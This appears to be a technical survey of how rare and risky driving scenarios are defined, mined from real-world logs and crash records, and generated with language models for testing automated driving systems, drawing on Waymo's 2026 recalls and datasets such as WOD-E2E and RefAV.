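# Generating Rare and Risky Driving Scenarios from Real-World Records with Language Models

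## Why driving systems are tested on rare events, and with what tools

Scenario-based testing checks automated driving systems on selected short stretches of traffic, many of them rare or dangerous, instead of letting a car drive until something goes wrong. Testers run the driving software through each stretch, usually in a simulator. Each stretch is called a scenario and consists of a road, the road users on it, what they do and the conditions, over a period of a few seconds to about a minute. The vehicle that the software drives is called the ego vehicle. Testers take scenarios from recordings of real traffic and from crash reports, and since about 2023 many research groups have used large language models to turn those records into new scenarios.

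Two recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, show the kind of situation testers look for. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's notice to the US road-safety regulator. The flood swept the car away in San Antonio without injuring anyone, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. Its interim remedy kept them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, while engineers worked on a final one. Later that month floodwater caught several more of its cars in Atlanta, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

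The second recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo first submitted on 17 June and amended in July, covers 3,871 vehicles. In April six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software either put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. By 29 June every driverless car had new software.

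After the fix, at least eight more Waymo cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so days after a further update (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company was still working on the remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

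Cones and floodwater are familiar hazards. Waymo said in May, according to Fox Business, that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the fleet would have made about 380,000 passes between 11 April and 18 May. The thirteen wrong entries reported in the June filing would then amount to about one in 30,000 passes. The rate on freeways alone must have been higher, since many of those zones were presumably on city streets and Waymo kept its cars off freeways for part of the period. Even so, these figures suggest why a company can have extensive experience with a hazard and still miss a version its software can't handle. People in the field often call this a corner case, though they disagree about what the term covers.

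### Why mileage is too slow

If a failure happens at random, on average once every m miles, the chance of driving n miles without meeting it is e^(−n/m). That chance falls below 5% once n reaches about three times m. Traffic crashes in the United States kill roughly one person per 100 million vehicle miles, so a company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A thousand cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 500 days to cover that distance.

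Waymo, which has come closer to such figures than most, had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). But miles driven before a software update are only indirect evidence about the updated system, and engineers cannot learn from a mileage total which situations the system needs to handle better. Harder questions, such as whether one system is slightly safer than another, take far more driving to answer. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the traditional requirement at billions of miles. Another survey from the same institute in Graz, *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), traces the field's turn away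 from road mileage to a 2016 analysis by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, which made this statistical argument.

PEGASUS, a German research project, formalised the alternative, scenario-based testing, in 2019, and safety standards have since adopted it. In the usual workflow, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, testers turn recorded traffic or expert knowledge into scenarios, store them in a database, select some by set criteria, run them in a simulator and assess the results. This is faster because it skips the uneventful miles. However, a failed scenario does not give a crash rate, because calculating one also requires knowing how often the situation arises on real roads.

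### From a sentence to exact numbers

A simulator cannot run a sentence such as "a slower car cuts in ahead on a motorway", so engineers describe scenarios at several levels of detail, a scheme introduced in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). The sentence is a functional scenario. A logical scenario, or scenario template, fixes the categories (a two-lane motorway, a cut-in from the right) and gives a range for each number. For the cut-in, the ego vehicle's speed might lie between 20 and 35 m/s, the other car's between 15 and 30 m/s, the gap between 5 and 60 m, and the duration of the lane change between 2 and 6 seconds. A concrete scenario gives each of these a single value, say 30 m/s, 20 m/s, 20 m and 3 seconds.

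Some authors add an abstract level between the sentence and the template, where the description is machine-readable but has no ranges yet. A concrete scenario also needs a pass/fail criterion, most obviously "no collision", before it becomes a test case (*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, 2020).

A single template with four open quantities, each taking ten values, gives 10,000 concrete scenarios, and two more such quantities bring the total to a million. Most of these will be harmless, so testers need a measure of danger that is quick to compute. The most common is time-to-collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. In the cut-in above, the gap is 20 m and the ego vehicle closes it at 10 m/s, so the time-to-collision is 2 seconds.

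Whether a time-to-collision of 2 seconds is dangerous depends on how soon the driver brakes. If the ego vehicle brakes at once, it can avoid the slower car with a fairly gentle deceleration of 2.5 m/s². After a one-second delay, half the gap is gone and the required deceleration doubles to 5 m/s². After a second and a half, it reaches 10 m/s², about the limit of good tyres on dry asphalt. Time-to-collision also assumes that both vehicles hold their speed and course, and it is of little use when two cars cross paths at a junction without touching. Researchers therefore also use required deceleration and post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. None of these measures counts actual accidents, and *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) lists all three as stand-ins for accident risk.

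### The records

Testers use several kinds of record, and one that serves as a generator's starting point is called a seed record. Most public driving datasets come from fleet logs, which are recordings from cars equipped with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The logs contain the position of every road user near the car, several times a second, but nearly all of the driving in them is ordinary.

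Drones and roadside sensors record traffic at a fixed place. The highD dataset, for instance, contains vehicle paths from drone footage of German motorways. Zhou and colleagues note that this method costs much less than running a fleet of sensor cars, but it covers only the stretch of road in view. A 2025 project covered 157 km of highway with 1,777 sensors. Its average position error was 2.14 m along the road, which hardly matters for traffic flow but matters a good deal for near misses. When a 5 m gap is closing at 10 m/s, an error of that size in the gap changes the time-to-collision from 0.5 seconds to about 0.3 or 0.7.

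Crash reports, by contrast, describe the rare event itself and cost little to use, but they consist of text, codes and sketches, with few exact positions or speeds. Researchers have nevertheless rebuilt scenarios from them for years. One team recreated 18 concrete scenarios from written crash descriptions, and another built a semi-automatic tool that turns accident sketches into simulations. Dashcam video can show the seconds before a real crash, but only from one moving camera, so software has to estimate the distances.

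### Simulators and the languages they read

Three simulators are common in this research. CARLA, which is open source, simulates a three-dimensional town and the camera images and lidar readings a car would receive there, so testers can connect a complete driving system to it. SUMO simulates traffic across a whole city or motorway network but produces no sensor images. MetaDrive is lighter than CARLA and runs fast enough to train driving software by trial and error over many short drives. It assembles road layouts from building blocks or loads recorded ones.

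A scenario description language specifies a scenario in a form that a simulator can run. OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard, stores the road users, their actions and the triggers for those actions in a structured file. A trigger might make a car change lanes once the gap behind it falls to 20 m. Scenic, which researchers at Berkeley introduced in 2019, is a small programming language whose programs can include random choices. For example, a Scenic program can place a parked car at a random point along the kerb, so each run yields a different concrete scenario. This makes Scenic well suited to writing templates.

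The simulator also has to control the other road users, and the simplest method is log replay, in which each of them repeats its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle does. The movements are real, but they stop making sense as soon as the ego vehicle does something the original car did not. If it brakes earlier, the car behind may run into it, and the simulator records a collision that an attentive human driver would have prevented. Waymo, which calls replay open-loop simulation, compares it to stepping into a video and considers it insufficient. In closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next, so the car behind brakes too, but this requires a believable model of how its driver reacts.

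A very common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a formula for following the car ahead that three traffic physicists published in 2000. Many studies use it for the surrounding traffic, and many also make it the ego vehicle, as the system under test. It computes an acceleration at every instant:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap, s*, is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car travels in a following time T (often 1.5 seconds) and a term that grows with Δv. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate. On an open road the equation's last term almost vanishes and the car settles near v₀. When the real gap falls below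 the desired one, the car brakes.

With typical motorway settings, the desired gap in the cut-in example is about 150 m, while the actual gap is 20 m. The formula therefore gives a braking rate of nearly 60 m/s², about six times what tyres can deliver. Simulators cap this value, but the car still stops closing in well before contact because IDM uses the exact gap and reacts without delay. In its basic form, IDM cannot steer and does not respond to a car that is still in the next lane or to a line of cones. Researchers like it because it takes very little compute and other groups can reproduce it exactly. But a high collision rate against IDM, meaning the share of simulated runs that end in a crash, may reflect these limitations, and it is weak evidence that the same scenarios would be difficult for a system like Waymo's.

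### What a language model adds

Before language models, most methods for generating scenarios searched over parameter values in a fixed template. Zhou and colleagues describe one routine in which engineers divide each parameter's range into intervals and choose a small set of cases that still covers the combinations of intervals. They then draw exact values at random, often in proportion to real traffic, and group the results to find representative hazardous cases. This works well for a cut-in on a motorway, but less well for rare or highly interactive situations in cities, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

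A more basic limit is that searching over speeds and gaps cannot add a row of cones to the cut-in template, because the template has no place for cones. Someone first has to think of the cones, and of the other hazard that might force the car between them. Experts did this by hand, using rules and catalogues of road elements. A language model can do part of this work from a crash report or a summary of a log. It can identify who did what, suggest another road user or another reason for the same manoeuvre, and write the result in a format that other software can process.

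The evidence that language models widen the range of ideas is modest so far. Zhao and colleagues cite a Qualcomm case study on automatic emergency braking in which language models helped identify 20% more hazardous scenarios than manual analysis. Finding more scenarios does not necessarily make the list better, and related work at Volvo Cars found that experts still had to check the models' output.

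Language models are less reliable with geometry. A scenario can read well and still require a car to turn more sharply than any car can, a risk that Zhou and colleagues raise for models that work only with text. Most systems in the survey by Zhao and colleagues therefore use the language model for one stage and leave the rest to other programs. In one system, the model converts an accident report into a structured list of facts. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, then computes the points each vehicle must drive through.

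## What counts as a corner case

Whether such a system has produced a corner case depends on the definition. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed many definitions since 2019, and they disagree about quite ordinary events. Three examples help compare the definitions: a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, an animal of a kind the driving software has never encountered stands on the road, and the car reaches a traffic jam.

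### An object the system cannot predict

In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) gave an early formal definition. A corner case exists when a relevant object is in a relevant location and a modern driving system cannot predict it. All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image may be unpredictable, but it doesn't count because it has no bearing on the driving. A pedestrian who behaves erratically is a relevant object, but doesn't count if they are far enough from the car and its future path. The team excluded situations the system can predict because they expected it to respond suitably. This expectation seems too optimistic, since a car can predict that a pedestrian is about to cross and still lack the room to stop.

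The detector they sketched makes the definition more precise. One neural network predicts each video frame from earlier ones, and the difference between the predicted and actual frames measures unpredictability. Another network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, eight of which count as relevant: people, riders, cars, trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles and bicycles. The pedestrian behind the van fits well because nothing in the earlier frames suggests a person. Slow cars in a jam do not fit because they are easy to predict. The animal meets the definition as worded, but the list has no class for animals, so the detector could catch one only by misclassifying it. The team hoped to address this later with a separate check for unknown objects.

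### Five levels of corner case

Several of the same researchers then sorted examples by type. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, kept the 2019 definition and arranged corner cases on five levels, roughly in order of how hard they should be to detect:

- Pixel level: part or all of the image is faulty, as with dead pixels or glare at the end of a tunnel.
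- Domain level: the whole setting has changed, as after heavy snow or on a first drive in Britain.
- Object level: something unfamiliar appears, such as a bear in a residential street.
- Scene level: familiar things turn up in an unusual place or number, such as a fallen tree on the road or a demonstration.
- Scenario level: the unusual part only becomes apparent over a sequence of images.

The scenario level has three subtypes. A risky scenario is familiar but could end in a collision; the team's example is overtaking a cyclist. A novel scenario is unfamiliar but harmless, such as joining a freeway when the training data contained no freeway entries. An anomalous scenario is both unfamiliar and dangerous, such as a person stepping onto the road from behind a parked construction trailer. That example is nearly the same as the one with the pedestrian and the van.

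All three test events fit this scheme, including the jam, because the team lists rush-hour congestion among the scene-level cases. Such a broad list is helpful for choosing what to record, one of the team's intended uses, but less helpful for deciding whether something is a corner case. Overtaking a cyclist is neither rare nor unknown, joining a freeway poses no special danger, and a rush-hour jam is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the system cannot predict it.

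### Edge cases and corner cases

Many authors use "edge case" and "corner case" as synonyms. Those who distinguish them mostly borrow from engineering, where an edge case has one quantity at its limit and a corner case has several at their limits at once, but their exact definitions differ.

*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines a corner case as a combination of normal operating conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these conditions, though the combination may be rare. An edge case is a rare situation that needs specific design work before the system can handle it safely. The icy road combination is an edge case only if it affects the system in some new way. An edge case can also look ordinary to a person, like a light haze that makes the perception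 software fail. A situation stops being an edge case once engineers have found and dealt with it.

Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, report a different distinction, in which an edge case has one parameter at an extreme value, such as exceptionally poor visibility, and a corner case combines several normal values. They also count new additions to traffic, such as electric scooters when they were introduced, as edge cases even if they are not rare. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary that the British standards body BSI has since revised, makes a similar distinction. It defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value and a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more values.

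But a note in the same vocabulary describes a corner case as a combination of rare values, which is much narrower. Suppose four conditions are each present in a tenth of all driving and occur independently. All four coincide in one part in 10,000, so the combination is rare although none of the conditions is. If each condition were present in only a thousandth of driving, two of them would coincide in one part in a million. Independence is a doubtful assumption, since ice and a low sun are both typical of winter.

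The German and American specification DIN SAE SPEC 91381 makes edge cases and corner cases even harder to distinguish. Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases*, quote the specification's definition of an edge case, under which "one or more parameters" may be extreme, or merely present, as long as the result challenges the system's capabilities. This covers most of what BSI would call corner cases. None of these documents defines "rare" with a number. Rahmani and colleagues doubt that a single threshold could work, because it would depend on the system, where it operates and what its makers regard as safe enough.

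### Low probability under the training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, replace lists of examples with a test against the training data. Let x be a new sensor sample, such as a camera image, and y its correct label, such as a map that gives the class of every pixel. Let P be the distribution of samples and labels in the data that the system saw during training. The new sample is a corner case if and only if

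P(x, y) ≈ 0

In other words, the training data contain practically nothing like this image with this label. The definition has two main forms. In a semantic corner case, an unfamiliar object occupies part of an otherwise familiar image:

P(y) ≈ 0, P(x_part) ≈ 0 and P(x) > 0

Here x_part is the region of the image that contains the object. In a covariate corner case, the whole image looks different but everything in it belongs to a known class:

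P(x) ≈ 0 and P(y) > 0

The team illustrates both with Cityscapes, a collection of street images that contains no bad weather and no aeroplanes. For a system trained on it, an aeroplane on the street would be a semantic corner case, and an ordinary street in fog would be a covariate one. An aeroplane in fog meets the general definition, but it meets neither of the two special ones if they are read strictly, because both the image as a whole and the label are unfamiliar. The team studies such combinations using a dataset of road obstacles to which they added artificial fog.

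The formulas are less exact in use than they look. No two photographs are identical, so every image has a tiny probability, and "near zero" can only mean low compared with other images. The proposed detector computes a score, for example from the distance between the new image and its nearest neighbours in the training data, and compares it with a threshold that someone has to choose.

A case, whether recorded or generated, stops being a corner case for a system once developers train the system on it. Schmidt and colleagues state that a kind of weather no longer counts as a corner case once a system has trained on it. A corner case is therefore always relative to a dataset, and one company's corner case may be routine for another.

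The system may still mishandle a case that has lost that status. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, warns that retraining sometimes fails to fix the problem, and cites a March 2026 report that a school district tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Waymo's cars also repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes after its software updates (section 1), which suggests the same caution, although the company has not said how far those updates involved new training data.

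Koopman also defines edge cases by what the training data lack, and adds that any mistake an automated vehicle makes without faulty equipment is by definition an edge case. The second claim goes too far, because it attributes every such mistake to missing data, even when the system had plenty of examples and learned the wrong thing from them.

The other consequence is that the density test excludes dangerous events if the training data include them. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian jumping out from behind a car, which they call "risky but known". This event is hard because the pedestrian is hidden and there is little time to react, and the remedy is to drive more slowly past parked cars. The team calls such events observability corner cases, because the current image does not contain the information the car needs, and leaves them to future work.

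Schmidt and colleagues' treatment of traffic jams is more convincing. Earlier work that followed the five levels classed a jam as an anomaly. But they point out that BMW and Daimler sell systems that take over the driving from a human only in traffic jams, so for those systems a jam is the normal case.

The density definition is difficult to use for scenario generation because it applies to single sensor samples, whereas a scenario lasts several seconds. A car that brakes for no reason on an empty motorway may look ordinary in every frame. The same test could in principle apply to road users' paths, but that would require a different model of what is normal.

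### A frequency cut-off

The KITScenes LongTail dataset contains a thousand nine-second scenarios recorded in and around Karlsruhe and other parts of south-west Germany. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*) selected them using a numerical rule and their own judgement. They took nuScenes, a widely used public dataset from Boston and Singapore, as the reference for normal driving. The rule orders categories from most to least common in a rank-frequency plot and adds up their shares. The categories that make up the first 80% are ordinary, and the rest are the long tail.

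About 88% of nuScenes scenarios take place in daylight, so night driving counts as long-tail. Driving straight on and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres, so all other manoeuvres count as long-tail too. The team also included overtaking and lane changes above 100 km/h, since no car in nuScenes goes much faster than 60 km/h. They chose road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather directly. They made an exception for normal driving at intersections, because a junction offers several reasonable routes and is therefore a good test of whether a system follows instructions.

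The rule is easy to reproduce, but night driving and overtaking on a motorway are rare only by the standard of nuScenes. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) reports nearly the same imbalance in nuScenes, about seven parts day to one part night, but treats night driving as an example of driving that is common and hard, with long-tail events in a separate class. The result also depends on how finely one divides the categories, since "driving straight on towards a bear" would be rare as its own category but falls within the 80% if it is counted as "driving straight on".

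### Risk, and the failure of a particular system

Other definitions are based on harm. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, defines a critical scenario as one that matters for design or testing and carries a potential risk of harm. Risk here combines how likely the scenario is with how severe the harm would be, so a common event with moderate consequences can rank above a very rare one. Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), notes collected for the workshop that Kalisvaart and colleagues describe, uses a narrower definition. It calls a scenario critical if the system has to make an emergency manoeuvre to avoid or soften a collision, or react to a failure of its own. By this definition, the pedestrian scenario is critical if the car is close enough, and the jam is critical only if the car approaches it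 too fast.

A third group of definitions depends on the system under test. In *A-Eye* (2022), a corner case is the moment when a safety driver, who sees the original camera image, has to brake or steer because a neural network has misread the scene. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) includes cases in which a model reaches its limits, as well as cases that experts identify from the sensor data or the traffic. For image classifiers, *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) links corner cases to inputs near the boundary between two classes, where errors are most likely. Under these definitions, the same street can be a corner case for one car and not for another, just as a situation that causes lidar to fail may not affect radar.

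*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much systems differ. Sun and colleagues ran five planners, programs that choose a car's path, on a public benchmark and listed the scenarios in which each one scored zero. The lists overlapped by only 17% to 44%. They attribute the low overlap to the benchmark's scoring, arguing that a good measure of difficulty should pick out much the same scenarios for every planner. When people instead judged whether a planner's path introduced a new threat, using 151 other scenes, the overlap was 73%.

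That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people found new threats in 65% of one planner's paths and 51% of another's, and two sets that large will overlap heavily by chance. The team also reports that other measures reach a similar overlap once they flag about half the scenes. The low overlap on the benchmark may partly reflect crude scoring, but it would also occur if planners have different weaknesses. In that case, a test set made from one planner's failures could miss many of another's.

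### The three events compared

| Definition | Pedestrian from behind a van | Unfamiliar animal on the road | Traffic jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolte and colleagues: relevant and unpredictable | Yes, if the system did not foresee it | Yes as worded, but their detector has no class for it | No |
| Breitenstein and colleagues: five levels | Yes, scenario level | Yes, object level | Yes, scene level |
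| BSI: rare value or combination | Corner case, if the combination is rare | Edge case | Neither |
| Schmidt and colleagues: near-zero probability in training data | No, if the data include such events | Yes, semantic | Only if the data lack jams |
| Wagner and colleagues: outside the most common 80% | No, by day and driving straight on | No, by day and driving straight on | No, by day and driving straight on |
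| Connected Automated Driving: emergency manoeuvre | Yes, at short range | Yes, at short range | Only if the car arrives too fast |
| *A-Eye*: the system misreads the scene | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system |

The 80% rule produces the same result for all three events because its categories cover only time of day and manoeuvre, not what is on the road. Wagner and colleagues could still have added any of these events by hand.

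Much of the disagreement comes from treating rarity, danger and difficulty for a given system as one property. A strange object far from the road, an example from Rahmani and colleagues, is rare but neither dangerous nor difficult. The pedestrian behind the van is dangerous but not new, and a car that slows beside parked vans may have no trouble with it. Light haze is common and harmless to most drivers, yet it may cause a particular perception system to fail. Rarity can mean rarity on the road or in the data. Koopman mentions high-visibility vests, which are common at roadworks but would be missing from training data if the cars that collected it avoided construction zones.

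*Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) measured approximations of danger, difficulty and rarity separately on recorded Waymo drives. It scored danger with fixed rules that respond to sharp braking or swerving, converging paths and closeness to the road's edge. It estimated difficulty by training five simple driving models on different parts of the data and measuring how much their chosen actions differed, which is only a rough guide to what would be hard for a finished system. It measured rarity by how seldom the recorded car's combination of acceleration and turning rate occurred in the whole dataset.

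*nuReasoning* (2026) also separates rarity from safety, and its pipeline uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to assess each clip on both. A clip has high value only if the unusual element clearly changed what the ego vehicle did, for instance by making it brake, wait or take another route. A bear blocking the lane would therefore count, unlike one asleep in a field. This requirement restores the relevance condition of Bolte and colleagues in a form that software can check against the recording.

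Generators usually optimise for danger. Several of the methods that Bogdoll and colleagues review search for critical situations that the car could still handle, although one aims at unfamiliar situations that stay close to real data. Danger is also easier to calculate than difficulty or rarity, since time-to-collision needs only positions and speeds. A generator that instead counts collisions with the ego vehicle measures danger and difficulty together, and the difficulty is specific to the driver model controlling that vehicle, often the Intelligent Driver Model. Unless the generator also scores how unusual its scenarios are, any rarity has to come from the prompt or the seed record.

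Crash reports, an obvious source of dangerous seed records, contain the situations that human drivers handled badly. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that an automated system may handle those perfectly yet often fail in situations that people manage safely every day. A generator that starts from crash reports and maximises near misses can therefore produce events that are dangerous but neither rare nor particularly hard for the system under test.

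## Building a scenario database from driving logs

Driving logs are mostly uneventful, so someone has to find the few useful seconds before a generator can use them as seed records. A scenario database holds the results of that search. Software cuts the recordings into scenarios, labels and measures each one, and stores them so that testers can retrieve, for example, every case in which a car closed in on a cyclist at a junction. Experts long wrote the rules for these steps, but since 2025 language models have taken over some of the searching and labelling. Crash reports need different methods because they contain no recorded paths to measure (section 4).

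### Cutting and labelling recordings by rule

RWTH Aachen University's scenario.center database uses rules to find scenarios. Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024) describe its pipeline in *scenario.center* and test it on inD, a public dataset of drone recordings from four German intersections.

Converters first translate the datasets, which vary in format and quality, into a common format called OMEGA. OMEGA also serves as a check on incoming data by setting minimum requirements for accuracy, for how a file represents objects and for the classes it uses. This check matters because every later label depends on the recorded positions and speeds, and the labeling rules cannot correct errors in them.

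Next the software finds intersections and roundabouts in the map, computes the area where paths can conflict, and merges or splits lane sections so that differently labelled maps become comparable. It then expresses each road user's position as a distance along a lane and an offset from the lane's centre line. A lane change therefore looks the same on a bend as on a straight road, and engineers can later move the scenario to a different road.

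The software then divides each drive into "enveloping scenarios", such as one vehicle's passage through one intersection, with that vehicle as the ego vehicle. Within each one, it detects events and base scenarios. An event occurs at a single moment, such as when another road user first becomes visible to the ego vehicle. A base scenario is a relation between two road users over a period of time, such as following, approaching or crossing. Experts wrote the detection rules for both. The software computes each underlying measure once and reuses it, so adding a rule takes little extra computation.

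The pipeline produced 7,538 enveloping scenarios, 59,253 base scenarios and nearly 3.6 million events from inD's 13,499 recorded paths. The team checked 150 randomly chosen base scenarios by hand and found no errors in their type or timing. With a sample of that size, the error rate could still be up to about 2%, or roughly 1,200 base scenarios. The check also covered only scenarios that the software had found, so it did not measure how many the software missed.

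The team lists three things to check besides the input: whether the scenario categories are well defined and complete, whether the detection software is reliable, and how much of real traffic the database covers. They note that completeness depends on what the database is used for, so they can only approximate it for the database as a whole.

Users can search scenario.center by scenario type, by a range of values such as time-to-collision, or by sequence. To search for a sequence, they draw a small graph, and the software turns each box into part of a database query. In the team's example, one box represents an ego vehicle and another a pedestrian or cyclist. A third box specifies that the ego vehicle is following that road user, a fourth that it is approaching them while driving straight through the intersection, and a fifth that these two phases occur right after one another. The team compared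 scenario.center with Pegasus, Sakura, ADScene and SafetyPool. By their account, only scenario.center could search for sequences, and SafetyPool was the only other database that covered city traffic.

The database stores recorded values and their distributions across all scenarios of the same type, so a tester can replay one real crossing conflict or draw new speeds and gaps from those distributions. Conflicts with a short time-to-collision were less common at the intersection with a 30 km/h speed limit than at the other three, where the limit is 50 km/h.

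By 2025 the project had broader aims. *scenario.center* (2025), the abstract of a German talk, describes it as a collaborative database that automatically builds a model of traffic from real recordings. A typical scenario lasts ten seconds and covers an intersection, a roundabout or an ordinary stretch of road. The database is also meant to estimate coverage, risk and how likely each scenario is to occur. These probabilities can only be as representative as the recordings, and four intersections would be a narrow basis.

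Rules like these find only scenarios that someone has described in advance. Clustering can instead form groups from the data, as REARL does with highD traffic (section 6), but both methods depend on what was recorded. If a recording contains only the paths of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, neither will find a mattress on the road.

### How Waymo narrowed 6.4 million miles to 0.03%

A search for unusual events can leave very little of a fleet's driving. In *WOD-E2E*, which presents a public Waymo dataset, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied their selection method to 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. Automated mining kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then accepted 30% of that, leaving roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

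The mining combined hand-written rules with a multimodal language model. It sorted logs into eleven categories:

- Places and manoeuvres: construction zones, intersections, single-lane manoeuvres and multi-lane manoeuvres.
- Other road users: pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins and special vehicles such as ambulances.
- Objects and the rest: debris and other foreign objects, a "spotlight" group of hand-picked cases, and everything else.

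Each category had fairly specific criteria. Those for construction included a uniformed person directing traffic and a road closure that changed the car's route. Other criteria covered cyclists losing control, an open car door on a narrow street, animals on the road and another driver running a traffic light. For the spotlight group, the team used Google's Gemini to search the database for particular unusual objects.

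Both hazards behind Waymo's 2026 recalls are on this list, since the debris category includes flooded roads. So Waymo was already collecting examples of both before the incidents in section 1.

The rules relied on labels that Waymo's software had produced automatically: detected objects, their tracks, the map and predictions of what each road user would do next. If the software missed an object or classified it as something ordinary, a rule about that object could not apply. This weakness matters because perception failures are among the things testers most want to find. The Gemini search offers another way to find such cases, but someone must first think of the object to search for. Both methods would probably miss events that look harmless, like the light haze in Koopman's example (section 2).

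The number of events the mining missed is unknown. Reviewers looked only at the 6,888 miles the software selected, so their 30% acceptance rate reflects its false alarms but not the events it missed. If one in a thousand of the rejected miles contained a suitable event, the mining would have missed about 6,400 miles, three times as many as the reviewers kept. Xu and colleagues say their scenarios occur with a frequency below 0.03%, but the mining results show only the share of miles their method found, and unusual events could be considerably more common.

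For further evidence of rarity, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate scenes from several datasets on a scale of 0 to 100, using front-camera images and a description of four rarity levels. WOD-E2E scored higher than the others throughout, and the top-scoring tenth of its scenes averaged about 93. These scores support the claim that WOD-E2E contains more unusual-looking scenes than the other datasets. They do not measure how often such scenes occur, because they also reflect each scene's complexity and risk.

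The published dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds. For each selected event, annotators marked the earliest frame in which the problem was visible. They then chose three possible paths for the next five seconds and scored each from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a safety fault, a late reaction or a broken traffic law, and one point for needless braking or inefficiency. The labels record several ways of handling the event, some of them poor, alongside what the car did.

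### Searching with a sentence

Fixed categories and graphs of boxes are both inconvenient for a tester with an unusual request. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025), a benchmark built at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether software can find a scenario from a plain-language description. The software has to decide whether the scenario occurs in a log, when it starts and ends, and which road users take part.

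RefAV uses 1,000 logs of 15 to 20 seconds from Argoverse 2, a public dataset with camera images, lidar, detailed maps and hand-checked tracks of objects in 30 categories. Each of its 10,000 queries pairs a description with a log. The described scenario is absent from the log in 2,090 of the queries, so a system that always reports a match loses points. The benchmark ignores anything more than 50 m from the ego vehicle because tracking at longer range is still poor. This excludes a good deal of motorway driving, where a car closing at 25 m/s covers 50 m in two seconds.

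Language models produced most of the queries. The team wrote 28 small functions for conditions such as turning, accelerating, being near another object or standing at a pedestrian crossing. They asked a model to combine these into programs and describe each program in a sentence. A second model checked that each description matched its program, and people reviewed both the code and video clips of the results. Only 120 queries came from people watching the logs for interesting behaviour. The other 9,880 describe combinations of the benchmark's own functions. This favours systems that search with those functions and makes the results less informative about the requests a test engineer might make.

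RefProg, the team's own search method, first uses tracking software to turn the sensor data into a list of objects and their paths. A language model then receives the query and the documentation for the functions, and writes a program that filters the list. The model never has access to the images.

One of the team's examples is a vehicle turning left through the ego vehicle's path while it is raining. A program for it, using the published functions, could look like this:

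```
vehicles = get_objects_of_category(log_dir, category='VEHICLE')
ego = get_objects_of_category(log_dir, category='EGO_VEHICLE')
turning_left = turning(vehicles, log_dir, direction='left')
result = reverse_relationship(being_crossed_by)(
             ego, turning_left, log_dir, direction='forward')
output_scenario(result, description, log_dir, output_dir)
```

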